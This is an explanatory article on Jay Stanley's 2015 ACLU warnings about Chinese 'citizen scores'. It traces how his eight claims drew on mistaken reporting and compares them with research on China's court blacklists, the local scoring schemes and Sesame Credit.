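# Jay Stanley's warnings about Chinese citizen scores

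## China's plan and Stanley's first warnings, 2012 to May 2015

The social credit system is a Chinese government programme for recording and publicising how far people, companies and officials comply with laws and obligations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for it in 2014. Jay Stanley, who works on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote one of the earliest and best-known Western accounts of it in October 2015. He described a "citizen score", a single number rating a person's general conduct, including their politics. Much of that description was wrong, but Stanley was writing mainly about the United States and had developed most of his argument before he knew much about China.

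The ACLU lists Stanley as a senior policy analyst in its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project and as editor of its Free Future blog. He recalled in *Reviving the Fourth Amendment and American Privacy* (2010) that he began working on privacy there about five weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. His work there has therefore dealt almost from the start with the security programmes that followed the attacks.

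### What the State Council planned

An American credit score summarizes only a person's record of repaying debt, and lenders use it to estimate whether that person will repay the next loan. Chinese planners began from much the same idea. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025) traces the first research to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in the late 1990s, when senior economists and policymakers feared that fraud, counterfeiting and unpaid debts would stifle a young market economy. They borrowed their principle from countries with established credit markets: a central record of past behaviour helps predict future risk, and people who know that others will read the record have a reason to behave. Scandals sustained these fears, including one in 2008 in which melamine in infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 other people in hospital.

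By 2014 the government's plans went beyond lending. In its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2014), dated 14 June, the State Council instructed every ministry and province to build credit records in government, commerce, society at large and the courts. Xinhua's *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014) reported the plan in English on 27 June. The outline set 2020 as the deadline for basic laws and standards for social credit, records covering the whole of society, a market in credit services, and working mechanisms to reward people who kept trust and punish those who broke it.

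Much of the Outline concerns businesses and officials. The State Council wanted records on mine safety, food and drug quality, tax, pricing, public tenders, advertising and unpaid wages. It called honesty in government the crux of the whole system and ordered honesty files on civil servants. It also planned to give every natural person in the country a credit record, and to record a "credit ranking" for members of a long list of occupations, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, journalists, tour guides and vets. Its plans for internet users were more intrusive. Officials would evaluate their online behaviour, record their "credit rank", blacklist people for swindling or rumourmongering, and restrict what those people could do online. Agencies would share their records, so that those who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step".

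These passages do not show that Beijing meant to score everybody, though a reader new to them could easily conclude that it did. As Daum points out in *Untrustworthy*, neither the planning document nor any other high-level legal authority for the system mentions a social credit score. He distinguishes three things that the English name covers: financial credit reporting of the kind many countries have, the enforcement of laws through blacklists and shared penalties, and moral education about honesty. A rank for tour guides and a rank for internet users are separate and have different purposes. The text gave no basis for a single score, but it did give one for the threat to speech, since "rumourmongering" is an offence that can be interpreted broadly in a country that censors the press.

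Some of the confusion comes from translation. In the Chinese term *shehui xinyong*, *shehui* means "social" or "public", and Groot, in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, translates *xinyong* simply as "trust". MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* gives *xinyong* a range of meanings, from financial creditworthiness to law-abidingness, honesty and integrity. "Public trust" is therefore closer to the breadth of the phrase than "social credit". An English reader sees "credit", thinks of a credit score, and imagines one agency extending that score to the rest of life. Song gives roughly this explanation in *The West May Be Wrong About China's Social Credit System*, and would prefer "social trust system". A better translation would still not have made the policy precise. According to Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, the national documents never define the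 term, although in essence it means complying with legal duties and keeping contracts.

### Eight companies and a real score

By early 2015, a company in China was running a scoring scheme. That January the People's Bank of China, the central bank, told eight non-bank institutions to be ready within six months to report on individuals' credit. It did so, according to Jiang (2015) in *Credit?*, because China had only 436 million credit cards for 1.36 billion people, so the banks knew nothing useful about a large part of the population, and people without a record struggled to borrow. Internet companies could see what their customers bought and whether they paid. The eight included firms under the control of Alibaba, Tencent and the insurer Ping An, according to the South China Morning Post's *PBOC calls on Alibaba, Tencent to help develop credit reporting market*. They had permission only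 to prepare and to try for a licence, and more than two years later none of them had one, as Caixin Global reported in *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017).

Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, introduced its entry the same month under the name Sesame Credit. The score ran from 350 to 950, and a higher score meant a lower chance of default. Five factors went into it, with weights that varied from person to person:

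- payment history, including credit cards and utility bills
- ability to meet obligations, judged partly from balances in Alipay, the group's payment service
- personal details, such as how long someone had lived at an address
- online behaviour, including the kinds of goods a person shopped for
- the online characteristics of the person's friends, and dealings with them

The data came from more than 300 million registered users and 37 million small businesses on Alibaba's marketplaces. Ant Financial said it collected data only with the user's knowledge and consent, and that nobody could see a score without the user's authorisation. It expected landlords and employers to consult the scores. It was already testing them with a dating site and with hotels, which let high scorers stay without paying in advance.

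In the spring of 2015, China had a state plan with no score in it and a commercial score that drew on people's shopping and their friends. A reader far away might easily have taken them for a single system.

### The Soviet Union as a reference point

On 5 October 2012, Stanley published *Would it be Easier to Fight Surveillance if the Soviets Were Still Around?*, in which he wondered, half seriously, whether privacy advocates should miss the Cold War. Phone companies were keeping records of their customers' movements, and other large companies were compiling dossiers on everyone they could. If the Soviet Union still existed, he thought, people might object that this was the kind of thing the Soviets did. Americans had defined themselves against that country for decades, so campaigners could point to it as an example of what Americans did not want to become.

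He compared the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, with a clause in the 1936 Soviet constitution that protected the home and private correspondence. The Soviet protection was worthless in practice. With the Soviets still around, he wrote, one could say that the American protection was at times in danger of becoming worthless too.

Stanley qualified this argument. He called it "a very narrow point" and described the end of Soviet tyranny as one of the most joyful events of the twentieth century. He also admitted that the Cold War had done enormous harm at home, and that American agencies had used the Soviet threat to justify much of their own spying. That last admission nearly defeats his argument, because if the Soviet threat was an excuse for surveillance, its disappearance did not obviously make privacy harder to defend. Stanley answered that the agencies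 had mostly kept those abuses secret, and had reason to. When the details came out in the 1970s, Congress investigated and new protections followed. By 2012, much comparable surveillance was public knowledge, but he saw little outrage.

Stanley's evidence for a change in public mood is stronger than his evidence that comparisons with the Soviet Union affected American politics. He showed that books mentioned the Soviet Union less often over time, while "Orwellian" held up better, but word counts cannot show that the comparison ever changed a vote. Civil rights is a better example. American leaders backed reform partly because segregation embarrassed them in front of the developing countries whose loyalty they wanted, and Stanley quoted Richard Nixon saying nearly as much in a 1960 television advertisement. But that is a different mechanism from the one Stanley started with. Nixon worried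 about what foreigners would think of America, while a campaigner who says "that's what the Soviets do" is appealing to what Americans think of themselves.

Stanley did not consider in 2012 that an extreme example can make anything milder look acceptable. Daum later raised this objection about China, arguing that when people compare their own governments and companies to an exaggerated China, they worry less about what those governments and companies are doing. On that view, a reference point is more useful when it is accurate, because a caricature makes it easy to say that nothing similar is happening at home.

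### PreCheck and the list that turns inside out

Stanley first mentions China in *The TSA's PreCheck Program* (2015), a post about an American airport scheme. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs PreCheck, which offers faster screening to travellers the agency has checked and approved. The post is dated 1 May 2015, but the ACLU's list of his work gives 13 April.

Stanley opened with China, writing that he had recently learned that each citizen there would receive a government score for behaviour, linked to the national identity card and based on criteria including finances, criminal record and social media. He called this "our nightmare scenario" for where American background checks might be heading. His description of the score closely follows an English report from the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which a user of the discussion site MetaFilter quoted on 5 May in *China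 announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015). That report was probably his source, directly or second-hand. Stanley's version is slightly more sinister because it links the score to the identity card, whereas the report said each adult would have a credit code "besides" the card.

Stanley then says little more about China, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it. He defined a blacklist as a list of people at a disadvantage compared with the general population, and a whitelist as a list of people with an advantage. Because both definitions are comparative, if 90% of travellers were on the whitelist, they would become the general population and the other 10% would be on a blacklist, even though nobody had compiled one. He thought PreCheck might be heading towards this outcome. The TSA had said it wanted to "maximize appropriate participation" in faster screening,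 planned more than 300 application centres, and had already admitted whole groups automatically, including members of Congress, federal judges and the armed forces.

Those groups led Stanley to ask whether the sorting made sense. A member of Congress is very unlikely to attack an aircraft, but so is a barber, a paediatrician or any random group of 535 Americans (the size of Congress). Suppose, for illustration, that one traveller in ten million is planning an attack, and that a background check always catches that person but wrongly rejects 1% of everybody else. Among ten million applicants, it would reject one attacker and about 100,000 harmless people. Real checks are surely less accurate. Stanley compared the sorting to telling head teachers to divide their pupils into those unlikely and those more likely to start shooting their classmates. He expected the lists to be biased and bitterly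 contested, and noted that school shootings were more common than attempted attacks on aircraft.

A defender of PreCheck can accept the arithmetic and still want the programme. The TSA only has to find people it can safely screen less, and spend the time it saves on the rest. It does not have to find the attacker among the applicants. Stanley partly conceded this when he wrote that, once one accepts a whitelist at all, some of the categories are hard to fault on security grounds. But if almost everyone is harmless, the agency learns very little from membership that it did not already know, and much of the case for screening members lightly applies to everyone else too.

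The last part of Stanley's argument is that travelers will face growing pressure to join PreCheck. As more people join, fewer remain in the ordinary queue, and it becomes easier to treat them harshly because fewer people will complain and a short queue leaves time for slow, intrusive searches. The worse the ordinary queue gets, the more people will submit to a background check to escape it, and Stanley pointed out that the TSA controlled both queues. The check could also expand. Applicants already gave fingerprints for an FBI database search and sat for an interview. In December 2014, he reported, the agency had floated adding social media records, location data and purchase history, which would bring PreCheck "uncomfortably close" to the Chinese system as he understood it.

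The point about comparison applies to voluntary schemes in general. Consent protects people only while refusing does them little harm, and refusing can become more harmful simply because others have joined, even if the rules stay the same. Sesame Credit, which Stanley did not mention in the post, is a good example. If most tenants let landlords see their scores, a tenant who declines looks like someone with something to hide, and the company's promise of consent protects tenants less than it did at the launch.

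The comparison doesn't fully support the word "blacklist", though. If the ordinary queue stays exactly as it was, people outside PreCheck have lost their place relative to others but are no worse off than before. Many of them will simply not have applied, perhaps because they seldom fly, whereas a blacklist normally implies that someone has judged the people on it. Stanley's conclusion therefore depends on his argument about pressure, which depends on how the TSA would behave. He had good evidence that the agency wanted more members and some evidence that it wanted more data, although floating an idea in a solicitation is a long way from adopting it. He showed that the agency had a motive and an opportunity to let the ordinary queue deteriorate, or to make it worse on purpose, but gave no example of it doing so. An agency that had cleared most of its passengers might instead relax the rules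 for the rest, if only to save money. Stanley kept at the question, and the ACLU's list includes a post from 5 May 2016 titled "Is the TSA Pressuring Americans Into Submitting to Background Checks?"

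## The October 2015 essay, its sources and its correction

On 5 October 2015, about five months after the PreCheck post, Stanley published *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* on the ACLU's website. This time China was his main subject. The short essay consists of a list of claims about China followed by four paragraphs on why Americans should care.

Stanley put a condition in front of the list. The claims held if an article he recommended, and "the little other reporting I've seen", were accurate. There were eight of them:

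1. Everybody has a score between 350 and 950, tied to the national identity card. It was "supposedly voluntary" for the moment, but the government had announced that it would be mandatory by 2020.
2. Alibaba and Tencent run the system. They also run all of China's social networks, so they know who people's friends are and what they say.
3. The score measures political compliance as well as ability to pay. Posting political opinions without permission lowers it, and so does posting about the Tiananmen Square massacre or the Shanghai stock market collapse.
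4. A person's score also falls if their friends post such things.
5. Anybody can look up anybody else's score online, and so find out which friends may be dragging down their own.
6. Hobbies, lifestyle and shopping count. Some purchases raise the score, while others, such as video games, lower it.
7. People with 700 points get easy access to a travel permit for Singapore, and people with 750 get a more valuable visa.
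8. Almost 100,000 people had boasted about their scores on China's equivalent of Twitter.

The first claim already runs two things together: the range is Sesame Credit's, and the 2020 deadline is the State Council's.

### Control without arrests

Stanley worried about how these features would work together. Companies record what people buy, what they say and whom they know, and software turns the record into a score. Rewards then give people a reason to care about their score, even if they don't care what the government thinks of them. So far, this describes a loyalty scheme with a political test. Scoring people on their friends makes it worse, because someone who never posts about politics can lose points through a friend who does.

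Suppose a woman needs 750 points for a visa, and her score falls from 752 to 748 because an old classmate posts about Tiananmen. She can ask him to stop or cut ties with him, and either choice suits the government, without any police involvement. If he has 200 friends, they all have the same reason to pressure him. Stanley thought arrests, beatings and shootings were crude by comparison. He described power changing from a hammer that strikes society from outside into a drug that works on it from within.

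The argument is good if its premises hold, but it depends on most of them. Friends' posts have to count toward the score, people have to know that they do, the rewards have to be worth having, and the score has to be hard to refuse. The 2020 deadline therefore matters more than it might seem, because people can leave a voluntary scheme that punishes them for their friends. Secrecy would weaken the pressure on any particular friend, because nobody could tell which friend had lowered their score. It might still have a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech for fear of surveillance or penalties.

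Stanley was more careful about the United States. He put the chance that Washington would "explicitly launch this kind of a program any time in the near future" at "nil". But he saw "consistent gravitational pulls" in the same direction on many American bureaucracies, public and private, and a real danger that many of the same dynamics would emerge over time. His two brief examples were PreCheck and law professor Frank Pasquale's observation that private credit scoring in America already had elements of the Chinese system.

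He also returned to his argument about the Soviet Union, hoping the Chinese system would become "household knowledge" in America and serve, as the old totalitarian states had, as the example of what to avoid. Critics often told the ACLU that the dangers it warned about were "merely theoretical", but he wrote that with the Chinese system a whole range of them no longer were. Unlike his prediction about American bureaucracies, this claim depended on what was actually happening in China, and dangers found only in a mistaken report were still theoretical.

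### Where the claims came from

Nearly everything on the list matches one article, *In China, Your Credit Score Is Now Affected By Your Political Opinions* (2015), on Privacy News Online. Rick Falkvinge, the founder of Sweden's Pirate Party, wrote it, and Private Internet Access, a company that sells software for private browsing, published it. Falkvinge, who was also not reporting from China, credited Kit, a Swedish news site, and quoted a sentence from China Daily Asia about Sesame Credit's use of data on hobbies, shopping habits and "interaction with friends".

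The political claim seems to have come from Kit. O'Neill credited Kit with the report that China had begun to grade people on their own and their friends' political opinions in the Daily Dot article *China's new credit reports are the government's latest censorship tool*. Inverse's *The Chinese Government Is Suppressing Dissent Through Crappy Credit Scores* also credited Kit with revealing the story. Lagerkvist (2015), a professor of Chinese, had published a similar warning in Sweden in July, writing that people with the wrong opinions might be unable to use their credit cards. It is unclear whether Kit's writers had read it.

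BIIA, a trade body for the credit information industry, traced the stories to a press release from Alitrip, an Alibaba travel affiliate. The release was about supplying Sesame scores for people applying for visas to Singapore and, through Luxembourg, to Europe's Schengen area. It listed the score's criteria, including "personal attributes" and "social network". According to BIIA, journalists read political opinions into "personal attributes" and friends' political opinions into "social network".

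That explanation is plausible, although BIIA had an industry to defend and did not defend it very well. It cited a Chinese law that bars credit agencies from collecting data on religion, genes, blood type and medical history, but it did not name political opinion among the barred items. It also argued that China should not be singled out because most financial technology companies in Europe and America used social media data in the same way, a point Stanley could have used to support his own warning.

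The claims grew stronger as writers repeated them. Falkvinge had written that Sesame Credit "or something very like it" would become mandatory from 2020. Stanley left out that qualification, which was the only sign that the app and the government's plan might be separate. Falkvinge himself had little evidence for connecting them. He added a note that Sesame Credit appeared to be a trial for the official system, and cited a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site. The claim about visas was also exaggerated in retelling. Alitrip was supplying scores for visa applications, Falkvinge called this a bureaucratic "fast track", and Inverse reported that 750 points gave Chinese citizens entry to the EU.

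Two of Stanley's details, the identity card and Tiananmen, are not in Falkvinge's article. Stanley had already mentioned the identity card in the PreCheck post, so he probably carried it over from his reading that spring. Falkvinge had referred only to "a different history than the official one", and Stanley may have supplied Tiananmen as the obvious example.

Falkvinge wrote that anybody could check anybody's score on a website called Credit China, but he gave the number of people listed there as 869,582, roughly one in 1,600 of China's population. A reader pointed out the discrepancy in the comments and added that Credit China was mostly about businesses and that the files on several major companies were almost empty. Another objected that the score came from an account with one company, and that a system like the one Falkvinge described would have to merge the records of Alibaba, Tencent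 and several others. The comments are still at the same web address, under a newer article, Flynn's *Is China's Social Credit System Really Orwell's Big Brother?* Flynn is more cautious than Falkvinge but still writes that buying too many video games lowers a citizen's score.

### The update of 8 October

Three days after publishing, Stanley added a note at the foot of the essay saying that he had begun to hear questions about his source. He linked to two examples without naming the writers. One may have been an article by Charlie Custer for Tech in Asia. Tech in Asia objected that Stanley had conflated private companies' scores with a government programme that would not be mandatory until 2020, according to Sullivan in *China's 'citizen score' ideas offer a glimpse of what your credit score could become*. Custer still thought some of the fears might eventually come true, and saw little in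 the Chinese government's history to suggest that it would hold back.

Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, carried a similar rebuttal in English, noting that Alibaba and Tencent were only two of the central bank's eight companies and that nobody had to use Sesame Credit. But the rebuttal also called Sesame Credit a subsystem of the national system, so foreigners were not the only ones confused.

In his note Stanley said he had included "a passing caution" that he had no direct knowledge of the source's accuracy. He wished he had been more explicit, given the language and cultural barriers and how little reporting there was by professional journalists who knew Chinese society. He did not withdraw the warning, writing that the Chinese scoring systems "still sound plenty bad" and that Americans still had to consider the danger that their own institutions would drift towards such systems.

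Stanley responded quickly and fairly candidly, adding a cautionary note to the essay and the words "Updated below" at the top of the page. But he left all eight claims unchanged and did not say which ones his critics disputed, so readers could not tell which to doubt. The only hint was that the note referred to "scoring systems", while the essay had described one comprehensive system.

### How the story spread

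By then other outlets had picked up the story. Computerworld's *ACLU: Orwellian Citizen Score, China's credit score system, is a warning for Americans* came out on 7 October, a day too early to include the update, according to the dateline on the copy that Forno (2015) forwarded to a mailing list. It left out the condition that Stanley had put before his list and stated as fact that every Chinese citizen was getting such a score. It also quoted his sentence about the "nil" chance of an American programme. Remarks by two China specialists, Lagerkvist and Rogier Creemers of Oxford, made the story look better confirmed than it was. Neither man was quoted as saying that a friend's post could lower anyone's score.

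Techdirt's *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'* repeated the claims without caution and added that the government was creating a caste system. The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* attributed the claims to Stanley but did not mention his update. Its writer, Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry, also said the score would draw on people's search history, which Stanley had not claimed.

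Reason's *China Said to Be Creating "Social Credit" Scores to Rule Citizens' Lives* was the most sceptical of the four. It called the system "almost too bad to be true", noted that few others were reporting it, and traced the political claims to Falkvinge. It did not mention the update either, and its quotation from Stanley left out his doubts. He had written that, if the reporting was accurate, China "appears to be" building a tool of social control. Reason's quotation replaces "appears to be" with an ellipsis and goes straight on to the list.

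Bloggers adapted the warning to their own readers. One reposted the essay with Falkvinge's article under a headline warning "Americans and Taiwanese", and another changed Computerworld's headline to address "Americans and Canadians". Tech Wire Asia's *How does China's new and terrifying credit score system work?* later repeated the claims about political posts and friends, citing Stanley.

In 2015 Falkvinge argued that the score would in effect breed a more obedient population, but he doubted that this was its main purpose. In *China is breeding its population to select for governmental obedience* (Private Internet Access, 2018), he repeated his original claims without correcting them and wrote that it would be a mistake to think the breeding was unintended.

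On 4 October 2018, almost exactly three years after Stanley's essay, Vice President Mike Pence raised the idea in a speech on China at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Friends of Tibet's *US Vice President Mike Pence expresses concerns for human rights in Tibet* quotes him as saying that China's rulers aimed by 2020 to introduce "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "social credit score". Pence could have come across the idea in many places by then, and nothing links his wording to Stanley. But the speech shows how familiar the score had become, since he could mention it to an American audience in a sentence or two.

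### Whether the exaggeration did harm

In July 2019 the journalists Emmanouilidou and Matsakis (2019) reviewed the coverage in a joint project for WIRED and the radio programme The World, and concluded that much of the Western media's account of social credit had been "outright false". Daum had already objected, in a piece published on 27 June, that exaggerated accounts of China make milder intrusions at home look acceptable by comparison.

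Daum also worried that a picture of citizens toiling under an all-seeing algorithm hides how subtle, "and even comfortable", control can be, and that it draws attention away from worse things in China, such as the repression in Xinjiang and the laws that restrict speech. If social credit is largely a way of enforcing the law, unjust laws may be a bigger problem than the system that enforces them.

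Stanley had made nearly the same point about comfort in 2015, when he contrasted the hammer with the drug. He and Daum agree about the kind of control to fear but disagree about whether a frightening example from abroad helps people notice it at home. The essay and the note beneath it make it clear enough that Stanley was warning Americans about their own institutions and using China as an illustration. That fairly answers anyone who accuses him of posing as an expert on China, but it doesn't answer Daum, who objects to the effect of a false illustration on the people who see it.

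The coverage from 2015 gives Stanley some support. Techdirt moved directly from the Chinese score to American employers and lenders who look through applicants' social media, and Gobry moved to the start-ups that were turning such data into credit ratings. Sullivan took the United States to be Stanley's "real point" and went on to discuss insurers and data brokers. None of them concluded that all was well at home. Pence's speech fits Daum's fear better, because he used the score to condemn Beijing, and his listeners could easily have seen it as only a foreign problem. But a few writers and one politician are little evidence of what the public made of the comparison.

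Even if Daum is wrong about the psychology, Stanley's argument has a problem, because it needed an example that was real as well as vivid. Americans already had a vivid fictional one in Orwell's *1984*. Stanley said the Soviet Union had been useful because it embodied the danger "in very real form", and he offered China as its replacement. After the objections came in, anyone who used his version of China would have to defend eight claims about a foreign country before getting to the United States. He would have done better with a smaller claim that he could have made at the time, that a private company was inviting landlords, hotels and a dating site to judge strangers by a number that depended partly on their friends.

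## What researchers found in China, 2016 to 2026

Researchers who studied Chinese documents found that the social credit system consists mostly of lists. An agency puts serious offenders in its own field on a blacklist, and may put especially compliant people or companies on a redlist. Other agencies then treat those on the blacklist worse and those on the redlist better, under agreements they have signed with one another. Some cities also score their residents, but no national authority does.

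### One debtor and the court's list

According to Chen, Lin and Liu's *Rule of Trust*, the best-developed blacklist is the judgment defaulter list kept by the Supreme People's Court. If a shop owner doesn't pay a supplier after a court orders him to, a 2013 rule allows the court to list him as a defaulter, and his name and identity number appear in a public online database. The rule doesn't require the court to tell him, so he may only find out when he tries to book a flight.

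The court shares its list with other bodies, and 44 institutions, including ministries, Communist Party departments and the state railway company, have agreed to act on it. The shop owner can no longer buy plane tickets or seats in the better classes of train. He can't buy property or a car, join the civil service, take a managerial post in a state-owned company or send his children to expensive private schools. Some courts also show defaulters' photographs on street screens, or arrange for phone companies to play a special ringtone to anyone who calls a defaulter.

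If the debtor pays, the court can remove him from the list and tell the other agencies to stop restricting him. If the court listed him by mistake, he has to apply to that court and then, if it refuses, to the court above it. Each has 15 days to decide. He gets no public hearing and stays on the list throughout, so even if he wins on appeal, he may spend a month under the restrictions after he first complains. Chen and colleagues also found it unclear whether other agencies correct their records as quickly as the courts do.

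The list held 9.59 million people at the end of 2017. By 2019 the official count had passed 13 million, about 1% of the population, and the authorities had refused more than 20 million plane ticket purchases. One traveller could account for several of those refusals. The court said in early 2018 that more than 2.2 million people on the list had paid or settled. It took this as proof that the list worked, though some of them would presumably have paid anyway.

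### Joint punishment beyond the courts

Other agencies soon wanted the same help with enforcement. Cheung and Chen report in *From Datafication to Data State* that by October 2020 national authorities had issued more than fifty agreements on joint punishment or reward, each for a field such as tax, tourism or environmental protection. In Daum's example, a company that regulators blacklist for selling tainted food may then have difficulty when it applies to trade securities. Most of these penalties concern licences, subsidies, public contracts and senior jobs.

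The travel bans, the best-known punishment in the system, fall mainly on people who have lost a court case and not complied with the ruling. Daum describes the bans as essentially unique to the court's list. This is a slight overstatement, because Chen and colleagues cite two notices from March 2018 that provided for fixed-term bans on planes and trains for "certain seriously untrustworthy people".

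Redlists have had less attention. They can include taxpayers with the top rating and young volunteers, who may receive preference in school admissions after three years of good records. Companies on redlists face fewer inspections and shorter procedures. Cheung and Chen point out that the state uses punishments mainly to enforce rules and rewards mainly to promote approved values, so the system's moral aims are easier to see in its rewards.

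### The places that did score people

Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began scoring its residents in 2010, four years before the national plan. Residents gained and lost points and received a grade from A to D. Low scores had unwelcome consequences, and the public objected. Cheung and Chen suggest that this opposition may explain why later local schemes rarely specify any punishment for a low score.

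Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each resident a score of up to 1,000 points. Residents lost points for traffic violations and earned a good rating for caring for elderly parents. High scorers got preferential treatment from government offices, while low scorers faced extra bureaucratic requirements. Rongcheng also counted "improper conduct" in petitioning as a breach of trust. Petitioning is the Chinese practice of taking a grievance to higher authorities. Of the local rules, this one comes closest to the citizen score Stanley described, because an official who dislikes a complaint can easily find the complainer's conduct improper.

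Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, searched public documents and apps for citizen score schemes between February and May 2024. They found 56, of which 55 belonged to cities and one to the island province of Hainan. An earlier count found at least 21 in May 2019. China has nearly 700 cities at prefecture and county level, so most people still lived somewhere without such a scheme.

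The published rules are often petty. In Changde, residents earn 20 points for a charitable donation and lose 30 for smoking where it is banned. Yiwu awards two points for a donation of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan (about $415 to $1,380), three for a larger one and none for a smaller one. A poor resident who donates a large share of their savings may therefore earn fewer points than a rich one who donates a small share. Hangzhou's scheme has more than five million registered users, but the city does not disclose its algorithm. Chen and Grossklags compared four schemes closely and found that none disclosed how much weight each factor carried.

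High scorers typically get discounted parking, library loans without a deposit, or hospital treatment before they pay. Daum argues that people lose points in these schemes only by breaking legal obligations, and that the existing penalty for an offence such as drunk driving matters far more than the lower score. He is probably right about most deductions. But the points for donations and family duties reward conduct well beyond what the law requires, and a city has to keep records of that conduct to reward it.

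### What became of Sesame Credit

The eight companies in the central bank's trial never got their licences. Chen and colleagues report that one reason was a conflict of interest, because a company that sells shopping and payment services has a motive to give its best customers better scores. Some users tried to raise their Sesame Credit scores by subscribing to more of Alibaba's services, and others by befriending people with higher scores.

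In February 2018 the government instead set up Baihang, the first company licensed to score individuals' credit. Its largest shareholder was an internet finance association that included the central bank, and the eight companies held the rest. Sesame Credit remained a commercial product. Chinese lawyers are still debating how to regulate such scores. Yang's *On the Inclusive and Prudent Regulation of Platform Personal Credit Scores* lists privacy risks, algorithmic discrimination and the chance that platforms will exploit gaps in credit regulation.

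In July 2015, three months before Stanley's essay, Ant Financial signed an agreement for Sesame Credit to receive data from the Supreme People's Court on people who had defaulted on court judgments. The data went only from the court to the company, so the official blacklist could affect someone's commercial score, but the score did not put anyone on the blacklist.

### Stanley's eight claims, checked

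The claim about political posts has some basis. *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on the Chinese economy, reports that behaviour damaging to social credit records often includes protesting and spreading unsanctioned information online. National guidelines from 2016 also count "disrupting the cyberspace order" among serious breaches of trust. So a political post may well count against its author in an official record somewhere in China, but none of this research shows a post about Tiananmen lowering a Sesame Credit score.

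The claim about friends is weaker. Sesame Credit considered users' social relationships, but that is far from lowering their scores for what their friends write. The state system puts pressure on people through others when a debt goes unpaid. A defaulter's children can lose a school place, and when a company defaults, its legal representative and the managers responsible can face restrictions. These are serious penalties for people who may have done nothing wrong, but they do not give anyone a reason to silence a friend.

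The video-game claim probably goes back to Li Yingyun, Sesame Credit's technology director, who told the magazine Caixin in 2015 that someone who played for ten hours a day would be considered idle. Li was illustrating what a company might infer from a person's habits. When the claim appeared in Stanley's list, it had changed into a rule that buying a game lowers a person's score.

| Stanley's claim | Verdict | Evidence |
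|---|---|---|
| Everybody has a score from 350 to 950, tied to the identity card and mandatory by 2020 | False | The range was Sesame Credit's, and joining was voluntary. State records do use the identity number, but there is no national score. |
| Alibaba and Tencent run the system | False | Courts and government agencies run the lists. The companies ran separate trials. |
| Political posts lower the score | Unsupported for Sesame Credit; partly true of some local systems | SCCEI reports that protest and unsanctioned information online often count. |
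| Friends' political posts lower the score | Unsupported | Sesame Credit considered social relationships, with no sign that it judged friends' posts. |
| Anybody can look up anybody's score | False | Sesame Credit users needed permission to see a friend's score. The court's blacklist is public. |
| Hobbies and shopping count, and video games lower the score | Partly true of Sesame Credit | Shopping behaviour counted. A set penalty for buying games is unsupported. |
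| Scores of 700 and 750 make visas easier to get | Roughly true of Sesame Credit | Applicants could use a score to support an application, which did not entitle them to a visa. |
| Almost 100,000 people boasted of their scores online | Unsupported | Chen and colleagues confirm that users prized high scores, but the number comes from Falkvinge's article. |

### How dangerous the real system is

Scholars who disagree about social credit mostly accept the same description of it. Even Chen and colleagues, among its harshest critics, wrote in 2018 that it used no artificial intelligence, real-time data or automated decisions, and gave nobody a national score. They also quoted a 2017 report by Mareike Ohlberg, Shazeda Ahmed and Bertram Lang, who thought that rivalry between ministries and companies might delay or even derail the project.

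Daum sees this as a fragmented and rather old-fashioned attempt to make people and businesses obey existing rules. Beijing's system for grading cities supports his view. Each city receives a monthly mark out of 100 for its work on social credit, and 53 of those points depend on indicators mainly about business, such as lending to small firms and the share of local companies with good records. Chen and Grossklags found that this grading system puts no particular emphasis on building personal scores. Cities can also lose points for misusing credit measures or extending them too far.

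The critics object to how people on the lists are punished. Chen and colleagues argue that the punishments are disproportionate because they have so little to do with the original offence. Banning a debtor from flights and luxury hotels makes some sense if he is hiding money, since he might otherwise spend it there. Barring a penniless debtor from many jobs makes much less sense, because he needs a wage to pay what he owes. Chen and colleagues fear that these barriers will create a lower social class shut out of much of public life.

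The courts had some justification for publishing defaulters' names. Chinese creditors had struggled for decades to collect what judges awarded them, and Cheung and Chen acknowledge that publishing the names helped remarkably. An unpaid supplier deserves justice too. But these are reasons for one list with a clear purpose, and they do little to justify the dozens that followed, or Henan province's decision to treat turning down a university place as a breach of trust.

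The law sets few limits on adding new offences. By the end of 2020, only nine provincial-level regions had passed regulations on social credit, and most of the system rested on policy documents. In spring 2020, several provinces quickly began blacklisting people who evaded quarantine or hid their contact with suspected COVID-19 patients. Many people would approve of the aim, but the episode shows that fragmentation does not necessarily restrain the system, since local officials could add a new offence within weeks.

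Officials have also used the system for openly political ends. In April 2018 China's aviation regulator ordered 36 foreign airlines to stop referring to Taiwan as a separate country on their websites, and threatened to record any that refused as seriously untrustworthy. Most complied. The regulator was using social credit to enforce political conformity, much as Stanley had feared, although it targeted companies.

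Cheung and Chen go further and warn of a "data state", in which the government monitors, evaluates and controls people through their data and leaves them little room to resist. They say this could happen if the parts of social credit were fully integrated and then connected to other government data programmes. That would take major changes, so their forecast and Daum's description of the present could both be right.

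### Police surveillance

The police carry out the most alarming data collection in China. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents, dating from 2004 to May 2020, and found that officials everywhere from the largest cities to tiny hamlets were buying cameras and other surveillance equipment. These systems were at best partly coordinated. Chen and colleagues describe a police programme that reportedly links medical histories, supermarket memberships and delivery records to people's identity numbers. They add that the authorities in Xinjiang have collected DNA, iris scans, fingerprints and blood types from Muslims.

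Nothing in the social credit files is nearly as intrusive. Daum describes them as public records that the government creates anyway, such as licences and administrative penalties. Both kinds of record include the identity number, which would make them easier to combine, and Chen and colleagues warn that the government may do so. But when the police stop a Uyghur at a checkpoint, social credit is not the reason.

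### What Chinese citizens think

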